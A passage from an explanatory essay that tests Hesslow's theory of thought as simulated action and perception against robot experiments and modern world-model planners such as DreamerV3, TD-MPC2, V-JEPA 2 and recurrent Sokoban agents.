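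These results show that a wrong prediction can be useful, but Hesslow's second assumption also requires predictions to resemble real perception. The 2005 robot's predicted inputs did not resemble real ones, and its hidden-unit activity only partly resembled the activity during real perception. The unit that normally responded to the rods stayed fully active throughout, as if a rod were always in view. The dispute over unconscious imagery in aphantasia depended on the same standard of resemblance.

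There is also a simpler explanation for the robot's behaviour. A timer that drove it straight for a fixed number of steps, then turned it right for four, would also have taken it round a square. One could distinguish a timer from a simulation by interfering with the robot's movements. If someone forced the wheels to turn left and fed that information to the predicting network, a simulation should produce the readings that a left turn would bring, while a timer would carry on as before. The 2005 study did not include this test.

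The robot is therefore better evidence for the idea of a chain than for the idea of simulated perception. It shows that a loop of self-generated inputs and responses can guide behaviour for a long time, but also that the loop can work when the inputs are not much like perceptions. So successful blind behaviour is not by itself evidence that a robot, or a person, is simulating what it would perceive.

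The experiment provides little evidence about covert action either, since the robot carried out every movement. This matters less than it might seem, because the robot received no feedback from its wheels in the blind phase. The same chain would have run if the researchers had disconnected them.

### Adding memory

If the mismatch came from a lack of memory, a robot with more memory should produce more accurate readings. Svensson, Morse and Ziemke (2009) tested this in *Representation as Internal Simulation* with a simulated e-puck, a round robot 70 millimetres across. It drove around a similar square, but with the kind of short-range sensors that the 2001 robot had failed with.

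They used an echo state network, which has a pool of units with fixed, random connections. Each input leaves a gradually fading trace in the pool, and training changes only how the network computes its output from these traces. With 150 units, the trace lasted about 20 steps. This was longer than any stretch in which the sensors detected no corner wall, so the network could distinguish the beginning of such a stretch from the end. The network learned to predict the next sensor readings and wheel speeds while a simple program drove the robot.

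In the blind phase, the robot followed nearly its usual path, and its predictions stayed close to the real readings for about 800 steps, or four laps. After that, the network still predicted corners, but at the wrong moments.

Svensson and colleagues proposed two standards for simulation. The stricter one requires internally generated states to resemble those of normal interaction, while the weaker one requires only that the same mechanisms produce both. They judged that their robot met the stricter standard, whereas the 2005 robot "did not actually simulate the sensory input". This makes the new robot a much better example of what Hesslow describes. Memory may not be the reason for the improvement, because the researchers had also gone back to training the network for accuracy, and they corrected its errors at every step instead of using evolution.

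Memory also raises a problem for the hypothesis. In 2004, van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik asked in *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour* whether the ability to simulate helps a robot at all, which the Skövde team had not tested. Their simulated robot moved along the bottom row of a grid while objects fell towards it and drifted sideways. It had to catch small objects and avoid large ones, using four sensors that detected only whether something was above them. The researchers could hide the object for the last few steps of each fall.

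They evolved three kinds of network for this task. Two were feedforward, with signals passing in only one direction, and the third was recurrent. Some versions of each had extra outputs that fed back into the inputs, so they could simulate their own sensor readings. This feedback helped the feedforward networks slightly when the object was hidden, but it gave the recurrent networks no general advantage because they already had memory.

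Van Dartel and colleagues concluded that the simulation hypothesis "may be too specific". Perhaps any internal feedback can get a robot through a period without input, and predicted perceptions are only one form of it. The step counter in the 2005 robot fits this suggestion well. But the task required the robot to keep track of one object for a few steps, which is closer to remembering than to planning a route. The researchers measured how often the robots succeeded, not whether the signals they fed back resembled sensor readings, so the networks with feedback may not have been simulating anything. The result weakens the argument that robots which steer blind must be simulating, but it doesn't show that simulation is useless for harder tasks.

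### Predicting corners and corridors

All these robots predicted one small step at a time, which is like planning a walk footstep by footstep. In a 2005 paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness*, Jon Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Ziemke tried to give a robot larger units of prediction. Their simulated Khepera robot followed the walls of two rooms of different sizes joined by a short corridor.

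One network sorted the stream of sensor readings and wheel speeds into categories that no one had defined in advance. It formed three, which the researchers recognised as following a wall, turning left at a corner and driving straight through the corridor. A second, recurrent network learned to predict which category would come next and how long the current one would last. After the robot had driven for a while, it stopped, and the second network ran on its own predictions for the equivalent of more than one lap. Because the robot stood still, this was closer to planning than the earlier blind phases were.

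The network got every category in the right order. The durations were about right for corners but often badly wrong for walls. One stretch of wall that took 6.5 seconds in reality lasted 1.2 seconds in the simulation, and another that took 3.4 seconds lasted 8.9. The simulated durations also repeated after every eight categories, which is half a lap. Both rooms produce the same order of walls, corners and corridor, so the network seems to have got the order right by simulating one room over and over instead of a large room followed by a small one.

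When Stening and colleagues divided the stream into five categories, the network never learned the whole sequence. At best it predicted 18 of the 20 changes in a lap and missed the two categories that occurred only once. This looks like the same problem as in 2001, when the robot failed to learn rare but important events.

### Judging a scene without moving

Heiko Hoffmann's *Perception through Visuomotor Anticipation in a Mobile Robot* (2007) used simulation for perception rather than steering. A real four-wheeled robot, with a camera that had a view in all directions, stood still in front of an arrangement of red bricks. From a single picture, it had to work out whether the bricks formed a passage or a dead end.

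The robot had first driven around at random and recorded how the camera image changed during 9,443 two-second movements. From these recordings it learned to predict a simplified image of 40 by 40 pixels. A separate small network predicted each pixel from the wheel speeds and the surrounding patch of the previous image. The errors built up so quickly that the image became useless after a few steps. Hoffmann therefore added a stage that cleaned up each predicted image by moving every part of it towards patterns from the recordings.

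To judge a scene, the robot simulated driving into it while avoiding the bricks. It classified the scene as a passage if the simulated drive reached open space and as a dead end if bricks blocked the way. Hoffmann trained the system six times and tested each version on 16 arrangements. Four versions got all 16 right. Of the other two, one mistook a single passage for a dead end and the other mistook four. In one of these cases, noise in the predicted images had produced a nonexistent brick that closed the gap.

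The robot could also judge its distance from a brick by simulating a drive towards it and counting the simulated steps needed to reach it. In both tasks, its perception of the scene depended on its own body, because a smaller robot can pass through a gap that stops a larger one. The predictions were images that a person could recognise, and the robot produced them while standing still. In both respects, the experiment fits Hesslow's account better than the blind drive of 2005 did.

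However, Hoffmann himself wrote the rules for choosing movements and for when to stop. He also tried letting the robot search through combinations of left and right turns until it found a way out. This took about 8,000 predictions for the 16 arrangements, compared with about 265 when the robot followed the obstacle-avoidance rules. Hoffmann concluded that anticipation can't produce behaviour just by testing every possible movement, and that some other process has to start a suitable plan. The same applies to the nurse, who has two options at every step.

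The simulated agent in Möller and Schenck's *Bootstrapping cognition from behavior* (2008) had less built in. It started with only a simple sense of good and bad outcomes and the ability to pick out basic image features. It learned to tell dead ends from corridors by simulating the effects of its actions.

In *Symbol manipulation by internal simulation of perception and behaviour* (2005), van Dartel and Postma evolved recurrent networks to solve 12 standard problems from the Tower of London ball puzzle. One version could only make moves, while the other could also simulate them, producing a move without making it and then receiving the arrangement of balls it would lead to. With 14 hidden units, both versions solved at least 95% of the problems, but the one that could simulate needed significantly fewer moves and came closer to human performance.

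The simulated moves seem to fit Hesslow's hypothesis less well than this result does. Most of the simulated arrangements either matched the current one or never occurred in the solution. In one problem, the network simulated the correct final arrangement eight times in a row before making its last move. Van Dartel and Postma suggest that the repetition built up enough activity in the network to produce the move, and did not serve to look ahead. As with the 2005 circuit, the feedback helped partly for a reason that has little to do with foresight.

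### Joining up routes

The nurse can probably plan a trip from X-ray to the canteen even if she has only ever gone to each from the ward. A robot that only replays a familiar circuit can't do this. In *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016), Billing and colleagues tested whether a simulation could combine pieces of different journeys.

The researchers used a simulated Kompaï, a robot designed for people's homes, in a simulated apartment. It had a laser scanner, whose output they reduced to 20 distances. A person drove the robot with a joystick four times along each of three routes: from the storage room to the kitchen, from the bed to the television, and from the bathroom to the lift. The robot learned from these demonstrations through Predictive Sequence Learning, which builds a large set of weighted rules rather than a neural network. Each rule predicts what the robot is likely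 to sense and do next after a certain sequence of events. If one event is not enough to predict the next, the method adds a rule based on a longer sequence.

The researchers then put the robot at each of the three starting points and gave it each of the three goals, which made nine journeys, six of them new. They set the goal by giving more weight to rules from the demonstrations that had ended at that goal. This weighting works like m, the input for what the nurse wants. The robot attempted each journey 20 times in the apartment and 20 times covertly. In the covert runs it received one real reading at the start, then held back its movements and generated its own perceptions.

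| | Real runs | Covert runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the correct goal | 65% | 75% |
| Reached a different goal | 29% | 7% |
| Reached no goal | 6% | 18% |

The robot could therefore simulate journeys it had never made. When it imagined going from the bed to the kitchen, for example, it began with what it had learned on the way to the television and after about ten seconds switched to what it had learned on the way to the kitchen. None of the robots in the earlier Skövde experiments had done anything like this, and the result partly answers the objection that associations can only repeat the past. However, the robot could only join known routes that shared a similar-looking stretch, so it could not work out a shortcut across unfamiliar ground.

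The table shows that the robot succeeded more often on imagined journeys than on real ones. Billing and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why mental practice is sometimes useful to athletes. But some of the imagined journeys succeeded by leaving out the difficult parts. The researchers had expected imagined journeys to take about as long as real ones, as Decety's imagined walks did, but in typical runs from the bed to the lift, the real journey took 29 seconds and the imagined one 18. The robot had imagined going through a door, and because the view beyond it resembled the view in front of the lift, the simulation skipped the corridor in between.

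In other cases the simulation got stuck. A typical real run from the storage room to the television took 18 seconds, while an imagined one took 30, with nearly all of the extra time spent in the storage room. Many rules fitted the readings there, so the imagined view probably kept shifting between possibilities. This uncertainty did little harm on a real journey, because the robot kept moving and got new readings from the apartment. These distortions suggest a way to test whether people simulate routes as this robot did. If they do, their imagined walks should be too short where two places look alike and too long where they are unsure what comes next.

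### From robots to brains

The robots show that some of the mechanisms Hesslow proposes are enough to produce certain kinds of behaviour. Svensson and colleagues call their own robot an "existence proof". In a square with four equal corridors, a chain of associations can continue beyond a few steps without a map or an inner observer to keep it on course, which a critic could have doubted before these experiments. The claim is weaker for more complicated worlds, where the researchers had to supply more of the system themselves, such as Hoffmann's rules for when to stop.

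The robots do not show that brains work in the same way. The nurse learned her way by walking around the hospital, whereas the 2005 robot's predicting network came from at least 10,000 generations of selection for driving blind and learned nothing from the robot's own experience. The robots of Hoffmann, Svensson and Billing are better models because they learned from a record of movements and their results, but their designers chose the learning methods mainly because they worked. Hoffmann says that we do not know whether the brain uses anticipation to judge a scene. He points out that people can tell whether a picture contains an animal in about 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a long simulation, and proposes timing other judgements to see which could depend on one.

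Behaviour alone can't settle whether a robot is simulating. The 2005 robot drove almost the same path with its sensor on as with it off, but it used different hidden units in each case. Ziemke and colleagues discovered this because they could read the value of every unit at every step. Anyone who could see only the path would have had good reason to think that the robot was simulating the rods.

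## How current AI planners imagine the future

The 2005 robot had to predict ten sensor values at each step. A single colour image of 640 by 360 pixels contains about 690,000 values, and most of them make no difference to what an agent should do next. Current AI planners therefore compress what they observe before they predict anything. Most of them have three parts:

- An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, which is a compressed internal code.
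- A world model takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. It is a forward model, like the nurse's association A.
- A policy picks an action for each latent state, like her response rule B. Some systems search through many possible actions instead, or combine a search with a policy.

A planner produces a latent rollout by repeatedly feeding the world model's prediction back in as its next input, together with another imagined action. The rollout is a series of predicted states for a series of imagined actions. The system does not move or receive new observations during a rollout. Some systems also have a decoder that turns latent states back into images. The decoder helps with training and lets people see the predictions, but the rollout can run without it.

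### A rollout in numbers

Suppose that a cart has to stop at a mark on the floor, and that the encoder has compressed the camera image into two numbers: the distance to the mark in metres and the speed in metres per step. (Real latent states have hundreds of numbers or more, usually without such a clear meaning.) At each step the cart can speed up by 1, slow down by 1 or hold its speed. The world model has learned two rules:

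next distance = distance − speed

next speed = speed + change in speed

The cart is 3 metres from the mark and moving at 1 metre per step. The planner compares two plans, each three steps long:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: hold, hold, slow down | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Plan B: speed up, slow down, slow down | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

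To choose between them, the planner needs a measure of success. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to collect as much of it as possible. Here the reward is minus the distance from the mark, so plan A earns −2, −1 and 0, while plan B earns −2, 0 and −1. Planners usually count later rewards for less. If each step reduces the weight by a factor of 0.9, the totals are:

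Plan A: −2 − (0.9 × 1) − 0 = −2.9

Plan B: −2 − 0 − (0.81 × 1) = −2.81

Plan B looks slightly better because the cart reaches the mark sooner, but the cart ends up a metre too far and the rollout stops before it has to come back. Many planners therefore add a learned estimate of the rewards still to come, called the value of the last state. This value is 0 for plan A, which ends with the cart parked on the mark, and −1 for plan B, because the cart spends one more step a metre away before returning. Weighted by 0.9³, or 0.729, the −1 lowers plan B's total to about −3.54, so the planner correctly chooses plan A.

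### Practising in imagination

Some agents use rollouts only to practise. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe one called DreamerV3, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3's latent state at time t has two parts: h, which carries information over from earlier steps, and z, which describes the present moment. With x for the observation and a for the action, the main equations are:

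h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

The first equation updates the memory from the previous state and action. The other two are alternative ways to get the second part of the state. The sign ~ means that the network produces a set of probabilities and draws the result from them. If the agent has just turned a corner in a maze, q infers this part from the memory and the new image, while p predicts it from memory alone, before any image arrives. A rollout uses p at every step. The memory lets the agent tell apart moments that look the same, which the 2005 robot could not do.

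Training pulls the predicted state towards the one the encoder infers from the real image. It also pulls the encoder's states towards ones that are easier to predict, but with only a tenth of the weight. This second pull could lead the network to make every state identical, which would be easy to predict but useless. To prevent this, training ignores differences that are already small, and a decoder has to reconstruct the image from the state, which forces the state to keep information about the image.

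Each rollout starts from a state that the agent has actually experienced. At each of 15 steps, the policy picks an action based on the current state, and the world model predicts the next state and its reward. A third network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. The policy then becomes more likely to choose the actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated.

In the video game Minecraft, the agent acts 20 times a second, so a 15-step rollout covers three quarters of a second. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so almost everything that matters happens after the rollout ends, and the agent relies on the critic to estimate it.

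When DreamerV3 acts, it encodes the latest image, updates its memory and samples an action from its policy. Hafner and colleagues write that it does this "without lookahead planning". It is more like a nurse who has already rehearsed many routes than like the nurse who works out her route at the ward desk.

With the same settings, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, mazes and control of simulated robots. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. But even at the end of training, they found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. In 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* still described DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn inside a latent world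 model.

### Learning Minecraft without playing it

DreamerV3 alternated between imagined and real experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted its successor, Dreamer 4, to learn Minecraft without interacting with the actual game, since a half-trained robot could do damage if it practised in the real world. They gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

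The training had three stages. The world model first learned to predict the recordings. The policy then learned to copy what the players did when they were working towards a given item. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings, while the world model itself stayed fixed. Comparing the agent before and after this last stage shows what the imagined practice added, over 1,000 one-hour games:

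| Item obtained | After copying only | After imagined practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice helped the agent only a little with the early items, which it could already obtain, and much more with the later ones. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The agent had no new experience of the game, so new experience cannot explain these gains.

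Dreamer 4 needed more guidance than these figures suggest. In the tests, the researchers gave it a fixed series of tasks, from chopping wood to mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out that it needed an iron pickaxe before it could mine diamonds. Its policy outputs each action directly, as DreamerV3's does, and Hafner and colleagues describe no search through alternatives during play.

They also let the current task influence the policy but not the world model's predictions, which depend only on what has happened and what the agent does. Otherwise the world model might learn that an agent looking for diamonds tends to find them, whatever it does. In the notation for the nurse, m is an input to B but not to A.

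To test Dreamer 4's world model by itself, the researchers had a person play inside it, with the model generating each new image in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. The earlier model often added large structures that the player hadn't built after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model can still take only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

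The world model needed surprisingly few examples of actions. When the researchers kept the record of actions for only 100 hours of the recordings, it still predicted the effects of actions with over 80% of the accuracy it gained from the full record. It learned most about the game from the video alone, and needed the actions mainly to learn how they change what happens next.

### Searching before each action

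Other agents run new rollouts before every action they take. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, present an agent that scores each imagined sequence of three actions in the same way as the cart example:

score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

R is the predicted reward for a step, Q is the estimated value of everything after the rollout, and γ is the factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The search for a high score works as follows:

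1. The encoder turns the current observation into z₀.
2. The agent draws 512 sequences of three actions. A policy network suggests 24 of them, and the rest are random variations around a current best guess.
3. The world model rolls out each sequence, and the agent scores it.
4. The agent takes the 64 best sequences and moves its guess towards their average, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
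5. It repeats this six times, or eight for bodies with many joints.
6. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and starts again, using the rest of its plan as the next guess.

The agent imagines more than 3,000 short futures for every action. It takes a new observation with each action, so prediction errors have little time to build up.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily help an agent act well, so they train the world model to predict only latent states, rewards and values. Ziemke's team had similarly scored the robot on its driving, not on the accuracy of its predictions. DreamerV3's results suggest the opposite approach, since its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations. Hansen's team found that TD-MPC2 did considerably better than DreamerV3 on difficult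 movement tasks, but TD-MPC2 cannot yet handle games in which the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, where DreamerV3 does well.

The researchers tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It learned to control a running dog with 38 action values. It also learned to pick up objects from a set of 74, succeeding in more than 60% of attempts, a task that none of the other methods they tried learned. A single large network learned 80 of the tasks together. Because the tasks were simulated, the results do not show how well the method would control a physical robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind for continuous movement as of the mid-2020s, but counts reliability outside the laboratory as an open problem.

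TD-MPC2's policy can also act without search. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared performance with and without search and found a gap, so the search sometimes chooses actions that the policy would not.

*FIRM-WM* (2026) reports a 92.7% success rate for a more recent planner on the Reacher task. The rate fell to 68.0% when the researchers removed the history-dependent part of the latent state, and to 16.0% when they trained the model on actions paired with the wrong outcomes. The two lower figures come from one training run each, but the differences are large. They suggest that this kind of planner can work to some extent without memory, but that its world model must learn which action leads to which result.

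### A robot arm with a picture of its goal

Meta's V-JEPA 2 has controlled physical robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict the latent code of the missing parts rather than their exact appearance. The network could therefore learn how a moving object continues on its path without predicting every leaf on a tree behind it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generating every detail of the future to predicting what is relevant in it.

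Training on videos does not teach a network what its own actions will do, so the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and records of how its hand moved. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the next latent state from earlier states and a movement of the hand.

The robot's goal is a photograph of the result the researchers want, and the encoder turns it into a latent state as well. The robot then looks for actions that minimise

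cost = ‖predicted latent state − goal latent state‖₁

This is the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between corresponding numbers, treating each difference as positive. If the cart's goal state is (0, 0), plan A ends there, at a distance of 0, while plan B ends at (−1, 0), at a distance of 1. The robot needs no reward, because its only measure of success is how close the predicted state is to the goal.

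The search is much like TD-MPC2's. The robot samples 800 possible actions, picks those that score best and samples new ones around them. After ten rounds, it performs the chosen action, takes another image and plans again. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan and can move the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.

The researchers tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that had learned to copy human demonstrations, in ten trials per task in each laboratory:

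| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, which is odd because the first task includes the second. With only 20 trials per task, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo on most tasks with objects.

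Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many samples as the latent model used. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of reaching tasks but never picked up an object and placed it. Planning was faster and more successful with the model that predicts a compact latent state, though the two models also differed in their training and design.

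In these tests, however, the robot looked only one action ahead. This was enough for reaching, because each movement could bring the hand closer to its position in the photograph, and the robot could use the next image to correct any mistake. In one case, the right movement was about 10 centimetres but the best-scoring one was about 5, so the robot would have moved too little and then moved again. Picking up a cup and placing it is different, because the hand may first have to move away from where the cup should end up. The researchers solved this by supplying two extra photographs, one of the object in the robot's grip and one of it near its destination. The robot worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4.

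People therefore supplied the most difficult part of the plan, its order. To work out the order on its own, the robot would need longer rollouts, in which errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The robot was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### Plans in a network without a world model

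DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2 have a world model because their designers built one. Researchers have also found planning in agents that nobody designed to plan. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent based on a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three-layer recurrent network runs three times before each move. The agent learned from rewards alone, and no part of it was designed to predict the next state. Such agents are very good at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when given extra time before the first move. This looks like planning, but the network might only have learned a large set of useful habits.

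Bush's team looked for plans in the network's activity. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, they asked whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the answers from the network's activity at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the information was already in the network and the probes did not have to work it out.

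When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed before the agent had moved. In one example, the arrows first showed a direct route that would not work, then a longer one in its place. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of what it would do grew steadily more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

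To test whether this readable plan affected what the agent did, the researchers altered it. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that the squares on the short route carried the code for "never" and the start of the long route carried the code for the direction they wanted. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random changes of the same size, it did so in only 28% to 34%.

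Redirecting a box was harder. The agent pushed it along the longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. In examples of the altered activity, the rest of the plan had changed to fit the new route, so the researchers had done more than force a single move. Nobody has yet performed this kind of test on the nurse's premotor areas.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in another network. They could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before pushing a box. Training had rewarded it for doing this.

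Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network stores its plan in what they call path channels, one set of activations for each direction. High activity at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. The connections between these channels encode the change in position that each move would cause, so the network had learned part of a world model without anyone giving it one.

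The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they meet, so it does not imagine its moves in the order it will make them. If a path is blocked, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, and another path can replace it. The nurse's simulated chain has no such mechanism, and it could not start at the X-ray department and work back to the ward, because each view has to prompt the next action.

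Sokoban suits this method well because the whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and the network's activity is laid out in a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

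## Whether an imagined rollout is covert action and perception

Engineers routinely say their planners "imagine" the future, and some have compared latent rollouts directly with human thought. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) introduces world models with the example of an observer who knows that an action is safe because there is water below, and would be catastrophic without it. Hamrick's *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (2019) makes the comparison in more detail, describing both human simulation and planning with a world model in terms of a state, an action and a rule for what follows. Mental rotation, for example, becomes a choice of actions that produce a series of mental images.

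People and planners can both predict what an action will lead to, but Hesslow's hypothesis requires more than prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead with a game engine that computes each next position exactly. These predictions come from the game's rules, not from anything like perception, and AlphaZero did not learn them from its own moves.

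### Six conditions

In 2009 Marques and Holland analysed what a system needs to think by internal simulation. As Schenck and colleagues summarise it, the system must hold covert motor states and internally generated sensory states, predict future sensory states, and have goals and ways to evaluate states and select actions. Almost any planner with a world model could meet these requirements. They don't cover where the simulation takes place or whether one imagined step leads to the next, which are the most distinctive points of Hesslow's account.

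A stricter test can be drawn up from what Hesslow wrote in 2012:

1. Same command. The imagined action is the signal that would normally drive behaviour, but the agent does not carry it out.
2. Shared machinery. The predicted state enters the parts of the system that handle real input.
3. Evocation. The imagined action brings about the prediction, through a link that the agent has learned.
4. Chaining. The predicted state prompts the next imagined action.
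5. No separate simulator. The parts that ordinarily perceive and act also do the simulating.
6. Use in deciding. The agent simulates instead of acting while it makes up its mind.

If Hesslow is right about the nurse at the ward desk, she meets all six, though he does not say that a system must. The table applies them to the planners described so far and to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model instead of using a game engine. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero plays all three board games at a superhuman level.

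| Condition | Practice in imagination (DreamerV3, Dreamer 4) | Search before each action (TD-MPC2, V-JEPA 2-AC, MuZero) | Plans inside a recurrent network (Sokoban agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command | Mostly: the policy that plays the game also picks the imagined actions, but there is no live action to hold back | Yes: each candidate is a possible command, and only the first step of the chosen plan goes ahead | Probably: changing the plan changes what the agent does |
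| Shared machinery | Yes, after the encoder: the policy reads real and predicted states alike | Yes, after the encoder: the same networks take real and predicted states | Yes: the same layers take in the board and hold the plan |
| Evocation | Yes: the world model predicts from the imagined action | Yes, for the same reason | Partly: the network has learned how a push shifts a box |
| Chaining | Yes: the policy reacts to each predicted state | V-JEPA 2-AC: no. TD-MPC2: in a few sequences. MuZero: largely | Partly: routes grow from both ends at once |
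| No separate simulator | Partly: the world model also does some of the perceiving | No: a distinct network makes the predictions | Yes: nobody added one |
| Use in deciding | No: it acts without looking ahead | Yes | Yes |

No design meets every condition, but some design meets each of them. Several verdicts are open to argument.

### Practising and deciding

Hamrick distinguishes background planning, which uses a model only while the agent is learning a policy, from decision-time planning, which uses a model while the agent deliberates. The survey *World Models* makes much the same distinction. DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, uses background planning, because it acts without looking ahead.

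DreamerV3 may still be simulating in Hesslow's sense. Hamrick connects background planning with the puzzle of how thought can change behaviour without new information. For instance, people who imagine throwing a ball may later throw better. Hesslow treats such mental practice as simulation, and cites Finke's finding that people who only imagined their pointing errors adjusted to the prisms. DreamerV3 would then be more like an athlete practising mentally than a nurse planning a route.

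The athlete, however, has a body that could make the throw and has to keep it still. DreamerV3's rollouts happen during training, while the agent is acting in some other part of the game. Its policy issues the same kind of command as in real play, but the command goes to the world model, so nothing has to suppress it. Hesslow describes covert action as "suppressed or unfinished", and DreamerV3's imagined actions are unfinished but not suppressed.

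DreamerV3's failure to simulate while deciding is also less serious than it looks, because its policy and world model can already run a chain together. It would meet the condition without any new parts if its designers let it run a chain before each move and act on the outcome.

The Sokoban agent raises a different doubt about covert action. It still seemed to plan when Bush and colleagues removed its own figure from the board. No movement was possible there, so the agent had none to withhold. Its plan may therefore be partly a forecast of where the boxes will go rather than a set of prepared movements. On normal boards, though, the researchers could redirect the agent by editing the plan, so the plan does at least help to drive behaviour.

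The searching planners clearly deliberate, but not the way people do. Hamrick pointed out in 2019 that many human simulations are slow, noisy and incomplete, and that a single mental rotation can take several seconds. Yet people accomplish a lot with a handful of them, while planning algorithms need many fast runs of a mostly accurate model. The contrast still holds for V-JEPA 2-AC, which makes about 8,000 predictions to choose one movement of the hand, far more than the nurse could make to find X-ray.

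### What prompts the next step

In Hesslow's chain, the imagined view of the lifts makes the nurse get ready to go down. V-JEPA 2-AC works in a different order. According to Assran and colleagues, it draws the action for every point in a sequence from a set of bell curves, and only then predicts where the sequence leads:

Chain: next action = B(predicted state)

Search: all actions drawn first, then all states predicted

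The nurse would be doing the same if she wrote out hundreds of lists such as "left, left, down, right", imagined where each one ended, and wrote new lists similar to the best. Nothing she imagined while following a list would change its next turn. The robot's final choice is the average of the curves, so it may carry out an action it never imagined. In the published tests it looked only one action ahead, so it imagined no chain of actions.

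This remains normal practice. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains the same kind of predictor on data from many robots, uses the same search and describes such sampling methods as the "workhorses" of planning with many possible actions. MuZero, however, uses a network to identify moves that look promising from each predicted state, and its search uses these to decide what to imagine next. The search can also go back and try another branch, which the nurse's simple chain could not do. In TD-MPC2, a policy generates a few of the action sequences by reacting to predicted states.

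DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 match Hesslow's diagram much more closely, because their policy and world model alternate as B and A do on the nurse's route. The robot that Schenck and colleagues built, drawing partly on Hesslow's theory, does the same while deciding whether it can get past some obstacles. One machine can therefore combine chaining with deciding, although Dreamer only chains and V-JEPA 2-AC only decides.

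All of these planners lack abstract actions such as "going to Paris". Their imagined steps are key presses, moves in a game or small movements of a hand. Dreamer 4 does have general goals, such as getting a diamond, but Hafner and colleagues kept these from directly influencing its predictions so that it would not learn to predict success.

That precaution points to a problem for Hesslow. Someone who has reached Paris every time she set out for it will have learned to associate setting out with seeing the Eiffel Tower, so she will imagine arriving even on a day when there are no trains. Imagining a plan is useful only if the imagined plan can fail. Hesslow could reply that she should imagine the trip in smaller steps, but he does not say what would prompt her to do so.

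### One system or two

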